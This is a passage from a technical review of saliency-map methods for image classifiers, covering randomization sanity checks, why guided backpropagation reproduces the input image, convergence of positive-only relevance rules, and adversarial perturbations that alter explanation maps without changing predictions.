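The averaged criterion is also easy to satisfy, because a method passes if its maps change on a single task, unless changes on different tasks cancel. That is enough to refute the claim that a method never depends on the model, which takes only one counterexample. But a radiologist with one classifier and one kind of scan needs to know whether the map depends on the model for those scans, and a pass on cut digits doesn't show that. Yona and Greenfeld drew the related conclusion that the test may be too weak to separate methods, and suggested comparing them task by task on purpose-built images.

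### Why noise gets the best score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more general objection, which applies to the similarity scores themselves. They began with a conflict between two kinds of test. The first was an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 patches that a map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a logit's value among the units of each lower layer according to what they contributed. The order was reversed in the weight randomization test. Binder and several of his co-authors had helped to invent LRP, so they had a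 stake in the outcome, as Sundararajan and Taly did in theirs.

The formula for SSIM explains part of the conflict. For one small window in maps A and B, with means μ, variances σ², covariance σ_AB and two small constants C₁ and C₂, it is:

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Only the second factor contains the covariance. If the covariance is never negative, SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and SSIM is then at most C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). In the weight test, a low SSIM counts as success, so a method that draws a fresh random number for each pixel succeeds without using the network. Binder and colleagues proved the same for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared distance between normalised maps. That distance is about 2 for unrelated maps centred on zero, and the plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2.

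Suppose a quarter of the variance in a map is a pattern that randomization leaves intact, and the rest is fine-grained noise that changes completely with any change to the weights. The correlation between the maps before and after randomization is then 0.25. A second method that shows the same pattern without the noise gets a correlation of 1. The first method looks far more sensitive to the model, although the two differ only in the noise.

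Whether the fluctuations in a plain gradient count as noise is debatable. They are exact derivatives, computed from the weights without random numbers, so a gradient map that changes when the weights are randomized does depend on the model. Binder and colleagues call the fluctuations noise because they vary greatly and have little to do with the prediction. That is fair if the map is meant to explain the prediction over a neighbourhood of the image, but less fair if it is meant to give the derivative at one point. Either way, the size of the change does not measure how well the map explains the prediction.

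Normalisation adds another distortion. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map by its extreme values, so one outlying pixel can set the scale for the whole map. Binder and colleagues instead divided by the square root of the mean squared score, which depends on all the pixels.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when an experimenter randomizes only the upper layers, because the lower layers still compute the same features. If those features do not respond to a patch of still water, nothing built on top of them can respond to it either, whatever its weights, so a faithful map will be dark over the water before and after randomization. They showed this with LRP maps of VGG-16, in which the surface of a lake and an expanse of grass remained unimportant while the outline of a fish remained important.

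Strong features also tend to stay strong. Take two groups of inputs to a unit, and let every activation in one group be at least K times as large as every activation in the other. Draw all the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total equals or exceeds it is at most:

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), where γ = √(size of weak group / size of strong group)

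For groups of equal size and K = 5, this is about 6 per cent. So the parts of the picture that activated the lower layers most will usually also dominate the random network's output. The theorem covers a single unit, but Binder and colleagues saw the same pattern in maps of whole networks.

Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections copy activations past a layer and add them back in. The network then behaves roughly like the sum of a part that depends on the randomized layer and a part that does not. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, and the map barely changed. This is correct behaviour, since the network itself had barely changed. The example applies more to the independent form of the test than to the cascade, which destroys the classifier at the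 first step.

These arguments can explain why maps remain quite similar after randomization, especially in absolute values, but not why they would remain identical. Random output weights change which features count for a class and which count against it, so at least the signs and relative sizes in a map that explains the class score should change. The theorem does not predict the finding by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf that a guided backpropagation map is the same before and after the last layer is randomized.

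The occlusion result does not contradict theirs either. In a photograph with one prominent object, blurring the object lowers the probability of the predicted class, so a map can score well by highlighting the object without showing why the network chose that class over another. Guided backpropagation may be good for locating the object but useless for explaining the choice of class. Binder and colleagues also concede that occlusion is an imperfect standard, partly because its results depend on what replaces the occluded patch.

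Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the map. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization had an effect, not to rank the methods that show one. Their wording became slightly milder over time. In the 2022 abstract they called the test "often overestimated", but in the version presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023 they wrote only that it "can be overinterpreted".

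### Two attempts at repair

Two of Binder's co-authors then helped to build replacements. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues describe two modified tests that they had introduced in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*.

One, Smooth MPRT (for model parameter randomisation test), deals with noise as SmoothGrad does, by averaging each network's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image. It then compares the two averages. As expected, the gradient-based methods lost some of their advantage, while guided backpropagation's scores hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If fine-grained noise were the main reason for the differences between methods, averaging should have narrowed the gap more. The test also makes it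 hard to tell SmoothGrad from the plain gradient, because it applies SmoothGrad's averaging to every method.

Hedström and colleagues ran this comparison from the bottom layer up, as Binder's group had suggested, because randomizing the early filters first leaves no features intact. The maps from every method changed faster in this order. Those from guided backpropagation and one form of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected when layers were randomized from the top down, now changed clearly. But the ranking of the methods changed only slightly, and in both orders the classifier's accuracy fell to chance after a single layer was randomized.

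Reversing the order of randomization changes what the test detects. When layers are randomized from the bottom up, a method can pass because it depends on the early filters, as guided backpropagation does, even if it cannot explain a classification.

The other repair, Efficient MPRT, gives up comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. It does this for the trained network and for one with entirely random weights:

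Efficient MPRT score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The reasoning is that a network that has learned nothing should give a less informative map, with scores spread more evenly over the bins. Because the test randomizes all the layers at once, their order no longer matters. The test also needs only two maps per image.

By this score, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the original test's result. No method was best across all the networks and data sets. Maps of random numbers should come last. They did worse than under the original test, but in some settings they still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP by small margins.

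However, a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. The two ten-pixel maps above have the same histogram, so changing one into the other would score zero, the same as no change. Dividing by the initial entropy also favours methods whose maps start with low entropy. With 100 bins, the entropy cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6, so a map that starts at 4 can score at most 0.15, while a map that starts at 2 can reach 1.3. Some of guided backpropagation's rise in the ranking may come from this division rather than from greater sensitivity to the weights.

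Hedström and colleagues checked whether each test's results stayed stable when the images or weights were disturbed slightly and changed when they were disturbed severely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of data, network and methods. At least one of the two repairs scored higher in every combination, though often by less than a standard deviation. In one VGG-16 comparison, the scores were 0.651 and 0.650. This is a modest gain in consistency, which doesn't show that the repaired tests measure the right thing.

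Neither repair has become the only standard. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of evaluation methods, still lists complete, layer-by-layer, top-down and bottom-up randomization as common practice. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses Efficient MPRT and a score called Random Logit for classifiers of satellite and aerial images.

### What a pass and a fail license

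Passing a randomization test shows only that the map depends in some way on the randomized weights. It doesn't show that a method with a lower similarity score is more faithful than one with a higher score. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tried produced maps that changed to some degree under randomization, so the test excluded none of them when used as a yes-or-no test of the whole network.

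A fail can support a stronger conclusion than a pass, but only after some checks. The experimenter has to compare the similarity score with the score for two unrelated maps of the same picture, such as the 0.42 on MNIST, and not with zero. The randomization must have changed what the network computes, which skip connections can prevent. The picture should also contain something else that a correct map could have highlighted. Otherwise, two correct maps may agree because there is only one object to find.

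The case against integrated gradients does not pass these checks. The surviving outline is a good reason to display the signs and to look at the average gradient without the multiplier, but it does not prove that the attributions ignore the weights. The case against guided backpropagation passes the checks for the upper layers. Two identical maps get the highest possible value on every similarity score, so choosing a different score would not change the result, and a network with random weights in its last layer cannot classify anything.

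Random Logit tests for the same weakness without random weights. It computes one map for the correct class and another for a different class in the same trained network, then measures the SSIM between them. This avoids the objection that a half-random network is unlike any that people would use, but noisy maps still have an advantage under SSIM.

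## Why guided backpropagation redraws the input image

A backward pass starts from the unit being explained, but it also uses records from the forward pass of which ReLUs were active and which position held the largest value in each pooling window. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) compared how much the starting unit and these records each contribute to the resulting picture. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the records fixed. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit in a layer, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started near the output.

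This finding casts doubt on how Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvolutional network. They searched a large collection for the images that excited a unit most, then computed the unit's map for those images. Because such images already show what the unit responds to, a map that mostly redraws them will seem to describe the unit, even if a different unit would have given the same map.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also built eight backward passes by combining different rules for ReLUs and for pooling. The backward pass recovered the edges in the photograph only when it included the extra ReLU that guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network apply to the signal. Using the recorded pooling positions made the pictures only slightly clearer.

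Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the plain gradient, too, was insensitive to the choice of unit, which seems to conflict with later results. Nie and colleagues computed maps of 10,000 ImageNet photographs for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between each photograph's two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network. Both findings can be true if changing the class alters the plain gradient at most pixels but leaves its cloud of bright dots over the same object. Two such clouds look alike when compared by eye, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did.

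### A random network that returns its input

Nie and colleagues explained the redrawing with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with N filters, followed by a ReLU and an output layer:

logit = Σⱼ Σᵢ vᵢⱼ · ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the image patch at position j as a list of p pixel values, wᵢ is a filter of the same size, and vᵢⱼ is an output weight. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

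Take a single patch y and scale it to length one. A filter fires, meaning that it passes a positive value through the ReLU, if w · y > 0. Working backwards from the logit, the two methods give this patch the following maps:

plain gradient = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢ, over the filters that fire

guided backpropagation = Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, over the filters that fire

Now split each filter into a part along the patch and a part u at right angles to it, so that w = (w · y)y + u. With Gaussian weights, the two parts are independent. Whether a filter fires depends only on w · y, so u still averages zero among the filters that fire. Their values of w · y are the positive half of a normal distribution, which has the mean c√(2/π). This gives:

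mean of w over the filters that fire = c√(2/π) · y ≈ 0.8c · y

The ReLU keeps only the filters that resemble the patch, so their average is a copy of the patch, although no filter contains information about the photograph. Guided backpropagation adds these filters with positive weights only, so the copy grows with every filter and reaches Nc²/(2π) · y on average. In the plain gradient, positive and negative output weights are equally common, so the copies cancel and leave noise. The same happens at every position, and guided backpropagation's overlapping copies add up to the photograph.

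Choosing another class changes which output weights are positive, and so which of the firing filters guided backpropagation adds up. But any large random selection of them has nearly the same average. Eight filters of length one, spaced 45 degrees apart, are enough to show this. For the input (1, 0), four of them fire. Suppose that two classes have opposite output weights:

| | Class A | Class B |
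|---|---|---|
| Output weight of filter (0.38, 0.92) | 1 | −1 |
| Output weight of filter (0.92, 0.38) | −1 | 1 |
| Output weight of filter (0.92, −0.38) | 1 | −1 |
| Output weight of filter (0.38, −0.92) | −1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | (0, 1.1) | (0, −1.1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1.3, 0.5) | (1.3, −0.5) |

The plain gradient for class B is the exact opposite of the one for class A. Both guided backpropagation maps lie within 23 degrees of the input, and more filters would bring them closer.

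The copy is not quite exact because each patch enters the sum scaled to the same length, so a dim patch comes out as strong as a bright one. Nie and colleagues get the image itself by assuming that all patches have equal length. They thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in their proof, but the short argument above reaches the same conclusion without that proof.

### Small filters and max-pooling

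An average over too few filters is mostly noise. Nie and colleagues show that the number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to p, the number of values in a patch. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, they estimate that on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. Comparing the average of the guided backpropagation sum with its random variation gives a rough rule for a single patch:

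length of the copy / length of the noise ≈ √(N/p) / π

In a fully connected network, each hidden unit receives the whole image, so p is 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With 4,096 hidden units, the ratio is about 0.05. Nie and colleagues tried this network on a photograph of a tabby cat, and its guided backpropagation map was noise. Even after they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the map was worse than one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. Convolution also helps because the patches overlap. With filters 7 pixels wide that move 2 pixels at a time, each pixel belongs to about 12 patches, and some of the noise from those patches cancels.

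The deconvolutional rule ignores whether a unit was active in the forward pass, so in the network with one convolutional layer it adds up filters whether or not they fired. Their average is zero, and the map is noise. Max-pooling, however, records the position of the largest value in each pooling window. ReLU outputs are zero or positive, so if any value in a window is positive, the largest one is too. The recorded positions therefore mostly point to filters that fired, and the deconvolutional rule can use them in place of the record of active ReLUs. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer, the deconvolutional map changed from noise to a recognisable cat.

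Pooling positions are an imperfect substitute for the record of active ReLUs because pooling discards the output of a filter that fired if the same window contains a larger value. Nie and colleagues think this may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvolutional maps. Guided backpropagation already has that record, and adding the pooling layer made no difference to it.

### What training changes

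Random filters point in all directions, so every patch has some that resemble it. Trained filters cover far fewer directions, and those in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so a smooth patch of sky activates few of them and fades from the map. Higher layers remove further patterns. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. In VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the whole photograph when the weights were random, but kept only parts of the photograph when the network was trained.

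To find out which layers do this filtering, they built copies of VGG-16 with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights above it. Each additional stage of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background. Training the fully connected layers at the top made almost no difference. In copies with only one random layer, the map was blurry if that layer was the first and clean if it was one of the last convolutional layers.

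Nie and colleagues also tried to explain why the trained top layers matter so little. They compared the incoming weights of two units in the first fully connected layer, found nearly identical histograms, and inferred that a backward pass from any unit in that layer gives nearly the same map. The inference is weak because two units with the same histogram can have their large weights on quite different inputs. The partly trained networks are better evidence that the top layers have little influence.

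Another test used a photograph of a panda, changed slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network hardly changed. This is what we would expect if those two methods copy the image, since the image itself was almost the same. The test used only one photograph, but it involved no random weights, so the objections to half-random networks don't apply.

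### Why positive scores converge

A common form of LRP has the same weakness as guided backpropagation, although its backward pass contains no ReLU. It uses the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions when it divides a unit's score among the units below. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, two related methods, use this rule too. Sixt and colleagues showed why it fails. Moving down one layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix Z that has no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product:

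map = Z₁Z₂ … Zₙ · v

where v selects the class. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a growing product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. All the columns of such a matrix are multiples of a single vector c, so multiplying it by any v gives a multiple of c. The upper layers can then only rescale the map or flip its sign, and rescaling has no visible effect because people normalise maps before viewing them.

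Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix are arrows that form a cone, and none of them has a negative coordinate. Multiplying by a second non-negative matrix produces positive mixtures of these arrows, which must lie inside the cone. Each further layer makes the cone narrower. Take a network with two units per layer in which each unit passes two thirds of its score to the unit directly below and one third to the other:

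| Layers passed | Map for unit 1 | Map for unit 2 | Cosine between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) | 0.997 |
| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) | 0.9997 |

Sixt and colleagues measured this in real networks by replacing the backward signal at an upper layer with random vectors, sending each one down separately, and computing the cosine between the results at each lower layer. A cosine of 1 means the map's direction no longer depends on the signal from above. They used 200 images and three networks. In the smallest network, which had six layers, the median cosine for the z⁺ rule exceeded 0.999999. In VGG-16, the rule produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. The cosine approaches 1 more slowly in convolutional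 layers with small filters than in fully connected layers, because each convolutional unit mixes signals from only a few positions.

The theorem doesn't cover every method that failed. Guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional network and RectGrad, which discards all but the strongest signals, apply a threshold to the backward signal, so their backward pass is not a plain product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues' analysis to explain why these methods fail. For PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by an estimate of the signal in the data, Sixt and colleagues could show convergence only by measurement. A version of LRP that includes negative contributions but gives positive ones twice the weight also converged. Maps can therefore still converge when the matrices have negative entries, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

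DeepLIFT passed because its positive and negative scores can affect each other. It tracks them separately, but a negative weight turns a negative score in one layer into a positive score in the layer below. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, each kind of score went through its own chain of matrices and the maps converged as the theorem predicts. This is their most convincing experiment because it changes only the feature they believed made DeepLIFT pass.

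Other researchers had already noticed that some of these maps hardly depend on the class, and had tried to fix this by subtracting a map for the other classes or by using a different rule in the top layers. Sixt and colleagues found that these changes made the maps more sensitive to the class but did not remove the convergence in the lower layers. They concede that this may not matter for every application. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, and local low-level features in a brain scan can be enough to predict it.

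### Reading the maps as information that got through

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule by one mechanism. They define the alignment of a map R with the input x as the cosine between them:

alignment = (R · x) / (‖R‖ ‖x‖)

They then show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule all bring the backward signal closer to the activations of the layer below by deleting terms from the true gradient. For guided backpropagation, suppose that unit i has activation aᵢ and receives the backward signal rᵢ. If the units have no bias terms, the inner product between the signal passed down and the activations below is Σ rᵢaᵢ. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so deleting the negative rᵢ increases this sum or leaves it unchanged.

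Zheng and colleagues proved that in a random network with one hidden layer, all these rules approximately return the input. Their proof requires only that the weights favour no direction, so it includes the Gaussian case of Nie and colleagues. In deeper networks, the upper layers have already aligned the signal with the activations, so the two are no longer independent and a further argument is needed. For this case, they proved that if a layer's weight vectors are at right angles and equally long, a signal proportional to the activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as a random signal does. Such a signal gives the most weight to the filters that best match the input, so alignment in one layer helps alignment in the next.

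Measurements on VGG-16 mostly agreed. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient rule with one of the modified rules, layer by layer from the top, the cosine similarity with the input rose. It rose much further in a random network than in the trained one, whose weight vectors are neither orthogonal nor equal in length. Weight vectors of equal length pointing in random directions did about as well as Gaussian ones, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did much worse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to uniform draws favouring some directions. That explanation is doubtful for filters with hundreds or thousands of entries, because sums over so many independent draws are nearly Gaussian.

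They also try to show that Sixt and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. When they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomizing them, the maps lost much of their content. They argue that if convergence were the whole explanation, the maps should keep their content after any change to the top layers. But the theorem on non-negative matrices excludes columns that are zero or at right angles to each other, and deleting most of the weights tends to create such columns. The experiment therefore shows that randomizing and deleting weights have different effects, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

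Strong activations are not needed to keep a map stable when the top layers change, although Binder and colleagues attribute the stability to them. Zheng and colleagues computed maps using only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, and again using only the smallest tenth above zero. The two maps differed for lower layers, but for upper layers both were nearly the same as the original map.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps should be read as the part of the input that the network uses in its decision, not as importance scores. On this reading, a guided backpropagation map can show what a network filters out and where, which may well help developers. The researchers started the backward pass from the activations of successive layers in VGG-16 and found that colour disappears in the lower layers and background in the upper ones. In one photograph of a loupe that the network mistook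 for a tub, a drain and a human figure became more prominent from layer to layer while colour and background faded.

Guided backpropagation gives the fullest copy of the photograph when the network has random weights, even though such a network can't classify anything. A detail's presence in the map is therefore no evidence that it affected the decision. The map shows which details activated units that pass signals on, and some of those units may favour other classes.

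Zheng and colleagues tested their interpretation by feeding the maps back into the network as input. They used a ResNet-18 trained on small pictures in ten classes, and measured how closely each unit's contribution to the class score matched its contribution for the original picture. The results formed two groups. In the first, the map alone produced nearly the same contributions as the picture, while in the second the contributions changed a great deal. The network had classified the pictures in the first group correctly more often.

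They repeated the test on networks with backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training that force a particular prediction. The map was enough to reproduce the network's decision for BadNet, which adds a distinctive feature to the picture, but not for WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture. It would help to run the same test on the output of an edge detector, because if plain outlines also reproduced the decision, the result would give no reason to credit the map.

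### Edges from a single filter

Adebayo and colleagues had derived a simpler result to explain why some saliency maps look like the output of an edge detector. Their network applies one filter of 3 by 3 weights at every position, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up:

S(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the unit at position (i, j) is active and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the plain gradient is:

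∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

The score of a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an even region, all nine are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same score. Near an edge, some units switch on or off and the score changes. A single row of pixels shows the effect. Let the filter compute −1 times the left neighbour plus 0.5 times the pixel plus 1 times the right neighbour, and let the row continue unchanged on both sides:

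| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output before the ReLU | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The bright and dark regions get the same score of 0.5, and only the pixels around the step stand out. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that something similar might happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it.

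The plain gradient is noise in Nie and colleagues' random network but shows edges in the one-filter network, where every output weight is 1 and so no copies cancel. Guided backpropagation gives exactly the same map in the one-filter network because it has no negative signals to remove. The map shows where units switch on and off when there is a single random filter, and approaches the input image when there are many filters and the output weights are positive.

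A NIPS 2018 reviewer did not accept this derivation as evidence against saliency methods, arguing that a network with one convolutional layer really is a combination of edge detection and local pooling, so a correct explanation of it might well show edges. The objection is sound, because the formula above is the true derivative and the map is right to show edges if the output depends on them. Since an accurate map could also resemble an edge detector's output, the case against guided backpropagation has to rest on the fact that its maps hardly change with the class.

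The other two reviewers questioned the comparison with an edge detector. One pointed out that neural networks process edges too, so some likeness is unsurprising, and asked for measurements. The other found the likeness only partial and noted that the maps highlight vegetation in front of a lighthouse in a way that an edge detector would not. The published paper includes similarity scores, which were highest for guided backpropagation and its variants. Adebayo and colleagues also blacked out everything except the edges in a photograph and found that the guided backpropagation map looked much the same as before.

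Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of a detector that subtracts from each pixel the one to its left. The two looked very similar at first glance, but the maps left out some background patches that the detector highlighted.

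## Small changes to the input that change the map

When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 classified it as a busby, the plain gradient map changed too. A map can also change when the class stays the same and the alteration is too small to see. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) built attacks that do this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They give the example of a clinician who might use a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Two scans that look identical and get the same diagnosis could lead the clinician to sample different tissue.

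These attacks do not change the network's weights, unlike the retraining in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). Adding the same constant to every pixel also changes some maps, but for a different reason.

### A gradient that swings while the output barely moves

A function of two inputs is enough to see how this can happen:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000 · x₂)

Changing x₂ by any amount moves the output by at most 0.02. But the derivative with respect to x₂ is 10 · cos(1000 · x₂), which can go from 10 to −10 when x₂ changes by about 0.003.

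| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 10) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0.00157) | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.01) |
| (1, 0.00314) | 1 | (1, −10) | (1, 0) |

The plain gradient makes x₂ ten times as important as x₁ at the first input, irrelevant at the second, and ten times as important with the opposite sign at the third.

For a smooth function in general, let g be the gradient at x and H the matrix of second derivatives. A small step d then has two effects:

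change in output ≈ g · d + ½ dᵀHd

gradient at x + d ≈ g + Hd

An attacker looks for a step d that makes Hd large but keeps g · d close to zero. At the second input in the table, the second derivative in x₂ is −10,000, so a step of 0.0001 changes the derivative by about −1 but the output by only 0.00005. The approximation holds only for steps much shorter than the wavelength. At the first input, for example, the second derivative is zero, but the gradient reverses 0.003 away.

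A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so H is zero almost everywhere. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders between pieces. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, traces the attacks to this piecewise linear structure. It also lists Grad-CAM among the methods that two early papers attacked, although neither paper tested it.

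### What averaging cures

Integrated gradients assigns x₂ exactly 0.01 · sin(1000 · x₂), which never exceeds 0.01, because the gradient's positive and negative swings along the path cancel. SmoothGrad also cancels them, but less completely when it averages fewer noisy copies. With 50 copies, a random error of about 1 remains, as large as the gradient for x₁.

Integrated gradients also needs enough points on the path. At x₂ = 0.50265, the path crosses exactly 80 waves and the correct attribution is zero. A sum over 40 evenly spaced points would sample the derivative at its maximum of 10 every time and give 5.03. A completeness check would reveal this error, because the attributions would not add up to the difference in output.

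Even an exact average doesn't always help. The function f = 10 · |x₁ − x₂| takes two ReLU units to compute, and a tiny change in x₂ reverses its map:

| Input | Output | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.501) | 0.01 | (−10, 10) | (−5, 5.01) |
| (0.5, 0.499) | 0.01 | (10, −10) | (5, −4.99) |

The straight line from (0, 0) stays on one side of the kink, so the gradient is constant along it and averaging has no effect. Completeness holds in both rows, but it constrains only the sum of the attributions. Averaging also has no effect in most ReLU networks without added constants. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. The gradient is then constant along any line from a black image, and integrated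 gradients reduces to gradient times input. Real classifiers have added constants, so averaging can give some protection, but the amount is not guaranteed.

### Attacks on photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had labelled correctly. They tried three goals:

- lowering the share of importance that fell on the pixels ranked highest at the start
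- moving the map's centre of mass as far as possible
- concentrating the map on a region chosen in advance

Each attack took 300 small steps, with a limit on how much any pixel could change. The researchers kept the image from these steps whose map had changed most without a change in the predicted label. Because a ReLU network has no useful second derivatives, they computed the steps on a copy with a smooth activation function and then tested the result on the original network. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the maps from all three methods shifted from the truck to a cloud above it.

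They measured how much a map changed by the rank correlation between the original and the new map, and by the overlap between their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. Random noise that raised or lowered every pixel by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, was enough to bring the average overlap below 30 per cent for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of about 50,000 pixels would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000. The deliberate attacks changed the maps far more than the noise did and hardly changed the classifier's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, both by these two measures and by the shift in the map's centre of mass.

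The overlap figure for random noise makes the maps seem more changed than they were. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, and that the shift in the centre of mass best matched how much a map seemed to have changed. If the highest score moves from one pixel to its neighbour, the overlap falls, but a viewer sees the same bright patch. The attacks that moved the patch to another part of the picture are much stronger evidence that small changes to the input can change the map.

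Ghorbani and colleagues explain the attacks' success partly by the number of pixels. Their simplest model applies one curved function q to a weighted sum, S = q(w · x). A step d changes every pixel's importance by the same relative amount:

relative change = (w · d) · q″(w · x) / q′(w · x)

If each pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · d, the dot product of the weights and the changes, equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the n weights are equal in size and the weight vector has length one, that sum is √n. With three colour values per pixel, √n is about 388 for a 224 by 224 photograph and 55 for a 32 by 32 one. This fits the finding that the small CIFAR-10 pictures were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

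Multiplying every pixel of the map by the same factor has no effect once the map is normalised, as all the maps in their experiments were. A successful attack needs at least two units that respond to different patterns, so that it can change how much each contributes to the gradient. In an appendix, they analyse a hidden layer whose units have orthogonal weight vectors. The step that changes the gradient most follows the weight vector of a single unit, while the gradient, the direction that changes the prediction most, combines the weight vectors of all the units. An attacker can therefore change the map a great deal without moving in the direction of the gradient.

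### Steering a map towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the whole map in advance. In one example, the map of the altered photograph spells out that somebody has manipulated the explanation. To reach a target map, they adjusted the image x′ by gradient descent to make this sum small:

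‖map(x′) − target map‖² + γ · ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

The second term keeps all the class probabilities close to their original values, which is stricter than keeping the label. The attack was tested on six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. For each method, it altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that VGG-16 would produce the map of a different photograph, such as a cat's map for a picture of a dog. The maps closely resembled their targets, no label changed, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other network designs.

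It is surprising that the attack succeeded against guided backpropagation, whose map hardly changed in the panda test. However, this attack targeted the map directly, whereas the alteration in the panda test targeted the class. A guided backpropagation map depends on which units are active, so an attacker can evidently change it by searching for the right units to switch on or off.

### The curvature of a level surface

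All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient is at right angles to this surface. If the gradient changes direction sharply over a short distance along the surface, the surface must be strongly curved there.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let n be the gradient scaled to length one, p and p₀ two nearby inputs with the same output, and λ the largest curvature of the surface around them. Under mild conditions, for a network with a smoothed ReLU:

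‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · (distance from p to p₀ along the surface) ≤ β · C · (the same distance)

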